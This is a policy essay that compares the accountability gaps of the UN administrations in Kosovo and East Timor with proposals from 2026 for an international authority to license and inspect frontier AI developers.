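# Accountability lessons from UN transitional administrations for an international AI authority

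## What UN transitional administrations were and whom they answered to

A transitional administration is an international body that governs a territory for a limited time, making its laws and running its public services. The United Nations set up its two most ambitious ones in 1999. UNMIK governed Kosovo from June of that year, and UNTAET governed East Timor from October 1999 to May 2002. In each place, one UN official could make and repeal laws, run the civil service, and appoint and dismiss judges. Residents had not chosen that official and could not remove him.

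Their experience is relevant to the proposed international AI authority, a body with power to set standards for advanced AI and to inspect or license the companies that build it. States have not yet acted on this proposal. Such an authority would exercise public power over people who did not elect it, and the two UN missions are among the few cases where an international body has done so on a large scale.

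### How the UN came to govern Kosovo and East Timor

In 1999 Kosovo was a province of Serbia, within the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of its inhabitants were ethnic Albanians. War between Yugoslav forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla force, led NATO to begin bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. In early June the Yugoslav government accepted a settlement that required its forces to leave Kosovo. On 10 June the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1244 (1999)*, which authorised the Secretary-General to establish an "international civil presence" to administer Kosovo. A military force with substantial NATO participation would operate alongside it. The civil presence became the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK).

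The Council left Kosovo's final status open. It promised the inhabitants "substantial autonomy" within Yugoslavia and a political process to decide that status. Yugoslavia therefore formally remained the sovereign, but Stahn (2001) explains in *International Territorial Administration in the former Yugoslavia* that UN rule suspended its sovereign rights in practice.

East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, had been under Indonesian occupation since 1975. In May 1999 Indonesia and Portugal agreed to let the UN organise a vote there, and on 30 August the East Timorese chose the path to independence. The violence that followed drove large numbers of people from their homes, and the Security Council sent in a multinational force in September. The Secretary-General outlined a transitional administration in a report of 4 October (United Nations, 1999). Three weeks later, *Security Council resolution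 1272 (1999) on the situation in East Timor* established UNTAET. Its task was easier than UNMIK's in one respect, because everyone knew the territory was heading for independence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 1999 | Security Council adopts Resolution 1244; UNMIK begins |
| 25 July 1999 | UNMIK's head signs its first regulation |
| 30 August 1999 | East Timorese vote for the path to independence |
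| 25 October 1999 | Security Council adopts Resolution 1272; UNTAET begins |
| 27 November 1999 | UNTAET's head signs its first regulation |
| January 2000 | UNMIK brings Kosovo's political leaders into a joint administration |
| October 2000 | Kosovo holds municipal elections |
| Late 2001 | Kosovo elects an assembly |
| 20 May 2002 | East Timor becomes independent; UNTAET ends |
| 17 February 2008 | Kosovo's assembly declares independence; UNMIK continues in reduced form |

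### Other international administrations

International organizations had governed territories before 1999. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, ran the Saar, a coal district between France and Germany, through a five-member commission from 1920 to 1935. The UN governed West New Guinea for about half a year in 1962 and 1963 before handing it to Indonesia. Stahn sorts the later missions by how much government the UN took over. In some it assisted a state that kept final authority, in others it held final authority over particular fields, and in a few it replaced the government altogether. Kosovo and East Timor were among the complete takeovers, which had been rare and short before 1999.

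Three missions of the 1990s are easy to confuse with the UN transitional administrations discussed here. In Cambodia, the UN mission took direct control of five fields, including defence and finance, while a council of the four Cambodian factions still held the country's sovereignty. In Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia, a UN administrator had complete control from 1996 to 1998, but only for the agreed purpose of moving the region from Serb to Croatian rule. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the High Representative was not a UN official. A group of states and organisations supporting the peace agreement nominated each one, and the Security Council endorsed the choice. The High Representative governed alongside Bosnian institutions but from 1997 could impose laws and dismiss elected officials, so the office differed from a UN administration more in the source of its power than in how people experienced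 it.

### One official with the powers of a government

In Resolution 1244 the Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint a Special Representative to "control the implementation" of the civil presence. The tasks it listed included basic civilian administration, law and order, the protection of human rights, reconstruction and the organisation of elections. The Council did not mention a power to make law.

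The UN mission in Kosovo, UNMIK, set out its own powers in *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999), which Special Representative Bernard Kouchner signed on 25 July 1999. Its first section gave UNMIK "all legislative and executive authority", including the administration of the judiciary, to be exercised by the Special Representative. He could appoint anyone to a post in the civil administration, including the courts, and could remove anyone from one. Existing law stayed in force only where it did not conflict with international human rights standards, UNMIK's mandate or any UNMIK regulation. UNMIK also took over the administration of Yugoslav and Serbian state property in Kosovo. The regulation took effect retroactively from 10 June.

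In the press release announcing the regulation, UNMIK (1999) presented it as a legislative basis for government powers that the Council had foreseen. This reading of the resolution is defensible, because nobody can run customs, courts and a police force for long without making rules. But it meant that UNMIK in effect decided the extent of its own power. Stahn, in *Accountability And Legitimacy In Practice*, regards the Council's silence on law-making as a weakness in UNMIK's authority. He describes the mission's reading as a broad one, which leading Western states supported and the Council did not contradict.

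Four months later, the Council was more explicit in Resolution 1272, which empowered UNTAET to exercise all legislative and executive authority, "including the administration of justice". It also welcomed the Secretary-General's plan for a Transitional Administrator who could enact new laws and change, suspend or repeal old ones. The first Transitional Administrator was Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official who had headed UNMIK for its first weeks. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999), which he signed in November, follows Kouchner's regulation closely, often word for word, but adds a duty to consult and cooperate closely with representatives of the East Timorese people. It also struck down six Indonesian security laws and abolished the death penalty.

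Few would object to those particular changes, but they show how much could be changed with a single signature, and both missions used the power freely. UNMIK's *Regulations 1999*, the mission's official list, includes rules on customs, currency and removing people from an area to secure public order, all issued within six weeks of the first regulation. Between them, the two missions went on to legislate on banking, tax, vehicle registration and road traffic. Stahn doubts whether all of this had enough to do with peace and security, the ground on which the Council had delegated the power.

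The office had two real limits, one military and one legal. In Kosovo, the NATO-led force answered to its own commanders, and the Special Representative could only coordinate with it. In East Timor, the troops, up to 8,950 of them, were part of UNTAET. The legal limit was that both regulations required everyone holding public office to observe international human rights standards, and UNTAET's named the treaties. But neither regulation provided for a court or any other body to decide whether the administration itself had complied.

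### A test for accountability

Whether that gap amounts to a lack of accountability depends on what the word means, and people use it loosely, often for anything that sounds like good government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, proposes a narrower use that makes it possible to check. Accountability, for Bovens, is a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. It has three parts:

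1. **Giving an account.** The actor has an obligation to inform the forum about its conduct and to explain and justify it.
2. **Being judged.** The forum can question the actor and pass judgement on the conduct.
3. **Facing consequences.** Something may happen to the actor as a result.

Scholars disagree about the third part. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. The sanction need not actually be imposed. It can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a forced resignation or a career ruined by publicity. Someone other than the forum can also impose it. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, usually cannot enforce a finding, but a parliament may take the finding up and put pressure on the minister. A complaints body that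 can only recommend can therefore pass the test, provided someone else is able and willing to act on what it finds.

Several practices commonly presented as accountability do not meet the definition. Publishing documents is useful to a forum but does not create one. Consultation comes before a decision rather than after it, as accountability does, and the people consulted usually have no power to judge the outcome. Control is broader than accountability because a superior can direct an official through orders or budgets without asking for a justification.

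The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same three steps. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Bovens's conditions to existing arrangements for governing AI, grouping them as information, debate and judgement, with consequences under judgement. He rates the US regulator of medical devices as strong because it publishes summaries of its decisions, its advisory committees discuss them, and it can order recalls or withdraw a product's authorisation. He rates the use of a proprietary risk-scoring program in American criminal sentencing as strained because trade secrecy blocks the information and there is no set forum where the developer or the court system must justify an error. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings.

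### Where the lines of answerability ran

In each of the two UN missions, the Special Representative answered to the Secretary-General, who had appointed him and could replace him. The Secretary-General answered to the Security Council, which asked for a first report on Kosovo within 30 days and more at regular intervals, and a first report on East Timor within three months and then one every six months. The Council could discuss these reports, criticise the missions and change their mandates. It could also let UNTAET lapse when its first term ended in January 2001, but UNMIK would continue until the Council decided otherwise.

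The relationship between the Special Representative and New York therefore formally met all three parts of Bovens's test. Hans Corell, then the UN's chief lawyer, is cited by Stahn as saying that his staff also reviewed UNMIK's draft regulations for conformity with the UN Charter, the mandate and human rights standards. In Bovens's terms this review was control more than accountability, because it took place inside the organisation and before the regulations were issued.

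The administrations had no such line of accountability to the population. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum to which public bodies may answer: elected representatives, courts, auditors and other inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups. Kosovo had no elected assembly until late 2001. Local leaders began to share the day-to-day management of UNMIK's administration in January 2000, but the regulation that brought them in (UNMIK 2000) left legislative and executive authority with the Special Representative. Each territory's Special Representative could remove its judges, and Stahn finds hardly any case, in any international administration, of a local court reviewing the administrators' acts. Even Yugoslavia, the formal sovereign over Kosovo, could do little more than protest. In November 1999 and March 2000 it sent out memoranda arguing that UNMIK and the NATO-led force had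 exceeded their mandate.

The duty to consult in East Timor gave local leaders a voice but no power to judge or sanction the administration. The League of Nations commission in the Saar had worked in much the same way, opening its decrees with a statement that it had consulted the people's elected representatives. In 1923 the territory's party leaders complained that the commission overrode their advisory council on everything important, and that people regarded the statement as "an insult and designed to mislead".

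The arrangement can reasonably be defended in its first months, because both territories had just come out of mass violence, neither had an elected government to which an administrator could answer, and in Kosovo any local body with real power would have prejudged the question of status. But this defence applies only to elected forums, since a court or a complaints office needs no election. Kosovo did later acquire an Ombudsperson Institution and a Human Rights Advisory Panel, but neither could bind the mission. Stahn also objects that an administrator sent to build democracy and the rule of law undermines the task by ruling without any check. He finds the excuse of improvisation less convincing after more than half a century of international experience in governing territory.

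After 1945 the UN placed a number of former colonies and other territories under trusteeship, under which a state governed them on the UN's behalf until they could govern themselves. A Trusteeship Council supervised those states, received written and oral petitions, and sent a visiting mission to the territories every three years. The system wound down when Palau, the last trust territory, became independent in 1994, and according to Stahn nobody discussed reviving it for Kosovo or East Timor. The Charter bars trusteeship over UN member states, although Stahn thinks a member could still voluntarily place part of its territory under it, and many governments would have seen a revival as a new form of colonialism. Inhabitants of Kosovo in July 1999 had no right before the Security Council equivalent to the right of trust territory inhabitants in the 1950s to petition the Trusteeship Council.

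## What an international AI authority would do, and how far the comparison holds

International organisations already publish principles for AI, but none can inspect an AI company or forbid it to train a model. The proposals current in December 2026 differ mainly in how much power they would give an international body. Most would let it set standards, the technical rules for testing and securing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Some would also let it inspect companies or states for compliance, and a few would let it decide who may train or release a model. An authority with all three powers would be fairly similar to the UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor, but one that only set standards would have little in common with them.

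### What political leaders proposed in 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and evaluation by independent experts. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, the measured levels of ability at which extra duties apply.

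The wording is cautious. "Enable verification" does not specify who would verify, so the institution might send its own inspectors or only develop test methods for national agencies to use. Convening states means only calling them to a meeting, and the signatories do not ask for licensing or a power to halt anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, already counted 21 countries a day after publication, and the text remains open to others. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the original list.

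UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to the UN news report in allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), although his term ends this month. A framework need not be an organisation, and neither report names a body that would carry out the oversight.

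When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed and said it should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would give each state the emergency power, whereas an international authority would hold it centrally.

Two of the companies that such a body would regulate have made requests similar to the leaders' call. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for common standards for testing frontier models and a system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei also wanted states to be able to assess each other's models and verify commitments, and suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support,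 such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These requests did not include licences.

All of this concerns the accountability of companies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the day after Bridgetown, "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," and he meant the firms that build the systems. The leaders who signed the September text did not discuss who would judge the institution they wanted to explore. That is understandable this early, but in 1999 the Security Council also put off the question.

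### What researchers have designed

Academic designs are more specific about powers. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes an International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. It would likewise develop standards, monitor and inspect, and spread access to AI's benefits. National institutes would first test new models and compare methods, and governments would turn the results into common safeguards. The agency would then monitor compliance remotely, and its auditors would eventually visit data centres.

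In this design, national governments issue the licences. A company planning a very large training run would notify its own regulator, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. It might need further approval before release. The international pressure would come from a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A country could import the advanced chips that frontier AI needs only if the agency had certified its regulation, so the certificate would work as a licence for the whole country.

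Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed an International AI Organisation a year earlier. Its precedents are the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. Belfield says the organisation would monitor and certify jurisdictions, while his own proposed agency would monitor companies and their computing facilities. He regards the difference as one of degree.

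Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as a threat to human survival, go further. Their draft international agreement would ban training above a set amount of computing power rather than license it, and would enforce the ban through inspections and by tracking the chips that make such training possible.

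| Proposal | Standards | Inspection | Licences or bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' joint call, September 2026 | Yes | Left open | None |
| UN risk framework, November 2026 | Yes | Independent evaluation, by a body not yet named | None |
| International AI Organisation, 2023 | Yes, for national regulation | Of states | Certifies states |
| International AI Agency with chips agreement, 2024 | Yes | Of companies and data centres, in time | Certifies national regimes; national regulators approve training |
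| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Limits on training | Of chips and data centres | Bans training above a set size |

Proposals that would grant more power have less political backing. Heads of government have signed up to the proposal in the first row, but no government has publicly adopted any of the last three. Belfield's plan has also lost part of its basis. He expected an agency to grow out of cooperation within a new network of national AI safety institutes, to which the United States belonged when he was writing.

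### Who supports such a body and who opposes it

The American government now opposes such an authority outright. In February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and added that governance must be local (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In September he told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). That month President Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

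The United States is still open to some cooperation on AI. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June a senior State Department official saw possible benefits in working with allies on certain national security threats. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington seems willing to exchange warnings with other governments, but not to accept a body that could judge American companies.

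US opposition affects the authority's legal form as well as its chances of success. Security Council resolutions created the missions in Kosovo and East Timor, but the United States could veto a resolution creating an AI authority, so the authority would need a treaty instead. An authority created without the United States could still set standards, but its inspectors would have no right to enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's data centres in the United States.

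China is friendlier to the UN, but its position on enforcement is harder to read. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked in November for support for the UN as the main channel for global technology governance. At the September meeting, China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). But in the November speech Fu also objected to technological barriers, to stretching the concept of national security, and to interference in other states' internal affairs. Those objections are hard to reconcile with a ban on chip exports to uncertified countries, and China might resist foreign inspectors in its data centres on the same grounds.

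China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, the organisation's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no power to inspect or license. Kazakhstan joined the organisation and also signed the September call, so governments do not have to choose between the two.

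Britain and France want common rules but were not among the original signatories. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. A large enough group of countries could enforce rules through such entry conditions without creating an international authority that would need to be held to account.

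### The powers side by side

A technical standard could have a similar practical effect to an UNMIK regulation, even though it binds a company only where a treaty or national law makes it binding. If a country needs a certificate to import chips, its parliament has little choice but to enact the standard.

An AI authority that sets the threshold for oversight also decides whom it oversees. Belfield notes that by 2024 several governments had settled on a similar threshold for extra scrutiny, about 10^26 calculations used in training. They intended to raise it over time so that it would cover only a few systems. But an authority that could change the threshold itself could also lower it, extending its reach to smaller companies and universities without a treaty amendment. This expansion could be less visible than UNMIK's, which relied on a broad reading of a Security Council resolution, because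 it would only require revising a technical annex.

Police and soldiers in the two territories could enter a house and seize what they found, by force if necessary. An AI inspector would enter a data centre only with the host state's permission. Much of the checking might not need a visit. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor does not learn what the chip is computing. Inspectors would still visit to check, for example, that nobody had tampered with the chips.

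Inspections by an AI authority would also carry less danger of force than those in Kosovo, and more danger of leaks. The people who live in a house can see it being searched, but an inspector with access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could copy the company's most valuable asset, and the company might never learn who had done it.

Permits are the closest match between the missions' work and an AI authority's. Both missions legislated on banking and vehicle registration, where people commonly need official permission before they act. A training licence would work the same way. Belfield compares it to the approval regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer would present evidence that the risk is acceptable, and the regulator could refuse if not satisfied.

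A company can usually challenge a national regulator's refusal of a licence in a national court. If an international agency refused the licence, or withdrew an entire country's certificate and so cut all its companies off from new chips, no court would automatically have jurisdiction. Unlike the Special Representatives, an AI authority would have no power to remove judges, but a company might still have no judge to hear its challenge.

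An emergency order is the bluntest of these powers. One of UNMIK's first regulations allowed the authorities to remove people from an area to secure public order. The AI equivalent would be an order to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use, and its effects would spread much further. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. Users in other countries lost access because of a government they had not elected and could not easily challenge. An international authority might give such users a forum, or it might impose similar shutdowns on a larger scale.

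These matches cover only a small part of what the UN did in Kosovo and East Timor, and nobody suggests that an AI authority should run courts, customs or a civil service.

### Where the comparison is weak

Unlike the UN mission in Kosovo, which was itself the government, an AI authority would govern no territory. The courts, parliaments and newspapers of its member states would keep working, and a person harmed by one of its decisions could at least start with them.

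The companies an international AI authority dealt with directly could also defend their own interests. Belfield expects international rules on frontier AI to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies, which can pay lawyers, lobby governments and threaten to move their business elsewhere. The authority may be more likely to give in to these companies than to oppress them, and the UN record contains few lessons about that danger.

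Consent is probably the largest difference. Yugoslavia consented while it was being bombed, whereas governments negotiating an AI treaty could write in a court, a complaints procedure, an end date and a right to leave.

But a government's consent does not cover everyone the authority would affect. The Secure Chips Agreement is meant to put pressure on countries that stay outside it. Many of the countries that joined would also have had little part in shaping the rules. According to Guterres in the allAfrica report, 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Nor does a treaty obtain the agreement of people who lose a service they depend on, or who are harmed by a model the authority wrongly approved.

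### Where the comparison is strong

Like the Special Representative's office, Belfield's agency would combine tasks that most states keep separate. It would write the safeguards and monitor compliance with them, and under the chips agreement its own finding would trigger the penalty. It would also have a duty to promote AI, which Belfield values because it gives states a reason to join. But that duty could also lead the agency to play down failures in the technology it inspects.

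An AI authority would probably be more secretive than the UN missions. UNMIK at least published its regulations. An AI authority could not publish a test result that explains how a model helps someone build a biological weapon, or the details of how a company guards its weights. Belfield expects evaluators to share their results with partners in confidence, and probably with the public too, perhaps after removing some details. If the authority may decide for itself what is too dangerous to disclose, it can withhold information whenever disclosure would embarrass it, which would weaken the first part of Bovens's test, giving an account. Some secrecy is unavoidable, so any workable forum would need members cleared to see the secret material.

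An AI authority created in haste could resemble the UN administrations even more closely. UNMIK claimed its full powers within weeks of its creation. Talks on an AI treaty may take years, which leaves time for safeguards, but a serious accident could shorten the talks. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites historians who found that, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider plans for international control that they would normally have dismissed as naive. An AI authority created after a similar shock might well receive broad powers first and safeguards later.

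### The rival comparison with the nuclear agency

Most people who imagine an international AI authority think of the IAEA, not of the UN administration in Kosovo. At the Security Council in September, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared regulating AI to regulating the atom. The comparison already has a critical literature, and Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. They add that software is harder to track than uranium and changes faster than institutions do, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments do not agree on the risks as they did after Hiroshima.

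Belfield answers several of these objections. He concedes that a trained model is intangible, but training one takes physical resources. If past trends continue, a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in the AI hardware supply chain are each controlled by one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list has at least six manufacturers. He defends the IAEA's record by noting that 178 of the 193 UN member states belonged to it when he wrote, and that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards. He also expects tests of actual models to settle some of the disagreement about risk.

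The argument about hardware is persuasive as long as the most capable models need enormous computing power. Belfield says his scenarios lose much of their appeal if better algorithms or training spread over many sites change that. The argument also does not cover models whose weights are already public, a problem for which Hatz finds no direct nuclear parallel. As for agreement, by September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were describing the risks to the Security Council in stark terms, and governments were mainly disputing whether an international body should do anything about them.

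Even if Belfield is right on every point, the nuclear comparison leaves a gap, because the IAEA deals mainly with states. A state concludes a safeguards agreement, grants the inspectors access and answers for what they find, while national regulators license the power plants. The IAEA's history therefore offers many lessons about verification, but comparatively few about what a person or company can do when an international body harms them. The UN missions, by contrast, exercised power directly over individuals, who then tried to challenge detentions, recover property or obtain compensation from an organisation that their courts could not try.

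Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the nuclear analogy for several purposes that do not need close similarity, including learning what to avoid. Similarly, the failures in Kosovo can guide the drafting of an AI authority even though such a body is not expected to collect customs duties. For an organisation that only certified states, the aviation, shipping and nuclear agencies would be better guides. The record of the UN administrations becomes more relevant as an authority deals more directly with companies and their users. The institution in the September call could still take either form.

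## Writing the mandate: powers, legal limits and an end date

The founding text of any AI authority will have to settle what the authority may do and when its power ends. Diplomats often leave such points vague so that governments can sign without agreeing on them. In Kosovo, this vagueness left the UN administration to settle them itself, and its choice of which law the courts would apply started a dispute that lasted until December 1999.

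### How a list of tasks became a government

In Resolution 1244, the UN Security Council gave the civil mission eleven "main responsibilities". It wrote that these "will include" the items listed, so there could be others. One item was to perform "basic civilian administrative functions where and as long as required", but the Council did not specify who would judge what Kosovo required. The wording hid a disagreement about Kosovo's future, and the resolution passed by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. *Kosovo in Limbo* (Chesterman, 2001) repeats a story from UN officials that Kouchner claimed to read the resolution twice every morning and still have no idea what "substantial autonomy" meant.

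Six weeks after the vote, Kouchner claimed full legislative and executive authority in UNMIK's first regulation. Careful readers soon mistook the mission's reading of its mandate for the Council's own words. *A Fragile Peace*, a report by the American advocacy group Human Rights First on a visit in autumn 1999, cites the resolution for a power to "change, repeal or suspend existing laws", a phrase the resolution does not contain. *No Exit Without Judiciary* (Day 2006) likewise credits the resolution with the sentence about legislative and executive authority from Kouchner's regulation. When nobody can contest a broad reading of a mandate in court, people come to treat that reading as the text.

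The UN's mission in Eastern Slavonia, which handed that region over to Croatia, had a much narrower mandate and a limited time to carry it out. According to Chesterman, its force commander, Johan Schoups, thought the very limited mandate partly explained the mission's relative success. But the mission also had a credible military force and fairly solid diplomatic support, so good drafting does not fully explain that success.

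### The dispute over which law applied

A single sentence in UNMIK's first regulation kept in force, with some exceptions, the laws that had applied in Kosovo "prior to 24 March 1999", the day NATO began bombing. UNMIK took this to mean Yugoslav federal law and Serbian law. Until 1989, however, Kosovo had been an autonomous province with its own criminal code. Serbia then removed that autonomy and replaced Kosovo's code with its own.

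Most of the judges whom UNMIK had appointed were Kosovo Albanians, and they refused to apply the Serbian code. *Justice Delayed In Kosovo* (Abrahams, 1999) quotes a judge from Prizren who said that UNMIK was "legitimising Serbia's occupation of Kosovo". Some lawyers also argued from the wording that the old Kosovo code had been law before 24 March 1999 too, and that Serbia had revoked it unlawfully. The dispute made little practical difference, because the judges accepted the federal codes and the Kosovo and Serbian codes were similar. When the old code did not cover a crime, such as drug trafficking, the judges borrowed from the newer law they had rejected.

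Accounts differ on why UNMIK chose the law of 1999. Strohmeyer, in *Collapse and Reconstruction of a Judicial System*, gives only practical reasons. UNMIK wanted to avoid a legal vacuum and to spare local lawyers from learning a foreign system. As the Special Representative's legal adviser that summer, Strohmeyer was well placed to know the reasons but also had a decision to defend. Chesterman reports that Russia pressed hard for a sign that Yugoslavia was still sovereign. Both accounts may be true, but the practical reasons favoured the older Kosovo code at least as much, because it was still in force when most of the new judges had last served, about ten years earlier.

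According to Abrahams, Kouchner met the judges and prosecutors on 15 August, three weeks after signing the regulation, and gave way. He did not change the written rule until 12 December, so for almost four months UNMIK tolerated its courts applying a different law from the one in its regulation.

### What the uncertainty did to the courts

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which ran one branch of UNMIK, monitored the courts. It counted 35 completed criminal trials by 15 December, none conducted under the Serbian code that UNMIK had prescribed (OSCE 1999). Abrahams reports that police and NATO-led soldiers sometimes followed one set of procedures while the courts followed another. Human Rights First could not tell whether the new judges' decisions to detain or release people were valid. UNMIK had no official gazette, so it publicized its regulations through press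 releases and leaflets.

The dispute was also one reason Serbs left the courts. The last four Serb judges and prosecutors resigned on 4 October, complaining that their Albanian colleagues applied the wrong law. They also cited poor security, discrimination against Serbs and low pay, and one Serb judge had already left after attackers beat him outside his apartment. So a clearer regulation alone might not have kept them. Strohmeyer writes that training for judges also started late because nobody had settled which law to teach.

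The backlog of trials was due more to a shortage of lay judges than to the legal confusion. In mid-December the authorities were holding 255 people, and prosecutors had more than 200 indictments ready. District courts could not try the cases without lay judges, and only Prizren had any. In early September UNMIK had dissolved the council that recommended appointments, and the council's successor started work only in late October.

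Kouchner replaced the disputed rule with UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/24* (1999). The applicable law became UNMIK's regulations and the law in force on 22 March 1989, with the regulations taking precedence. Courts could fill gaps with later laws that were not discriminatory. Kouchner backdated the regulation to 10 June, which gave the judges a legal basis for what they had been doing. Acts that officials had taken under the old rule remained valid. Defendants in criminal cases were entitled to the most favourable provision in force at any time since March 1989.

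The new regulation settled the political quarrel but left a technical problem. The OSCE's review of the courts from February to July 2000 found four possible sources of law with no clear order of precedence. UNMIK's regulations overrode the 1989 law, but the new regulation did not state whether human rights standards overrode both. The Special Representative answered the question for domestic law in June 2000, in a letter to the president of the Belgrade bar association rather than in a regulation. OSCE monitors attended 77 trials over the same six months and heard international human rights standards mentioned in only two.

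### Human rights duties without a judge

Regulation 1999/24 repeated the duty of office holders to observe human rights standards and listed eight instruments, including the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2000 the OSCE's monitors said it was undisputed that this duty covered the Special Representative, but they found no legal remedy against his decisions. Chesterman found no forum in Kosovo or New York where anyone could challenge UNMIK. In theory a complaint could reach the Security Council in a report on the mission, but the mission wrote those reports.

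UNMIK could therefore interpret its own obligations. In 2001, when critics objected to detentions ordered by the Special Representative, its officials replied that Kosovo resembled the emergencies for which human rights treaties allow exceptions. They added that the Council had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. Stahn (2005), in *Justice Under Transitional Administration*, calls this position untenable, partly because a government must formally declare that it is relying on such an exception, and UNMIK had not. No court had jurisdiction to decide the point.

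Kouchner's regulation also invited courts to ask the Special Representative to clarify it. The answer was only "for the consideration of the courts", so judges could formally disagree. Stahn nevertheless compares the arrangement to socialist states where the executive controlled the meaning of the law. The comparison seems harsh for an optional procedure, but the Special Representative could also dismiss the judge who had asked.

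In East Timor, UNTAET had equally broad powers but accepted more checks on them. Detainees could challenge their arrest before a judge. Separate regulations let people challenge in court certain decisions on logging and protected places, and allowed a court to review public procurement decisions. Stahn credits UNTAET with behaving more like a domestic government under law, although he still calls its style authoritarian. Its example weakens the claim that courts would paralyse an emergency administration. But the Transitional Administrator had granted these rights by regulation and could have repealed them the same way, so they would have been safer in the Council's resolution.

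### One veto can end a mission or keep it alive

The Security Council gave UNTAET a fixed first term and renewed its mandate twice, the second time only until East Timor's independence in May 2002. Any permanent member could have ended the mission earlier by vetoing a renewal.

The Council gave UNMIK an initial 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Closing the mission therefore takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In October 2026 the United States called for UNMIK's closure and Russia and China objected, as Sufaj (2026) reports in *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*. Russia wanted the mission strengthened, according to *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026). UNMIK's survival does limited harm today because it no longer governs Kosovo, but the same clause would also have protected it when it held all public power.

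In Resolution 2803, the Security Council welcomed the Board of Peace as a transitional administration for Gaza and authorised it and an international force until 31 December 2027, subject to any further Council decision. The Council adopted the resolution on 17 November 2025 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. US President Donald Trump chairs the Board.

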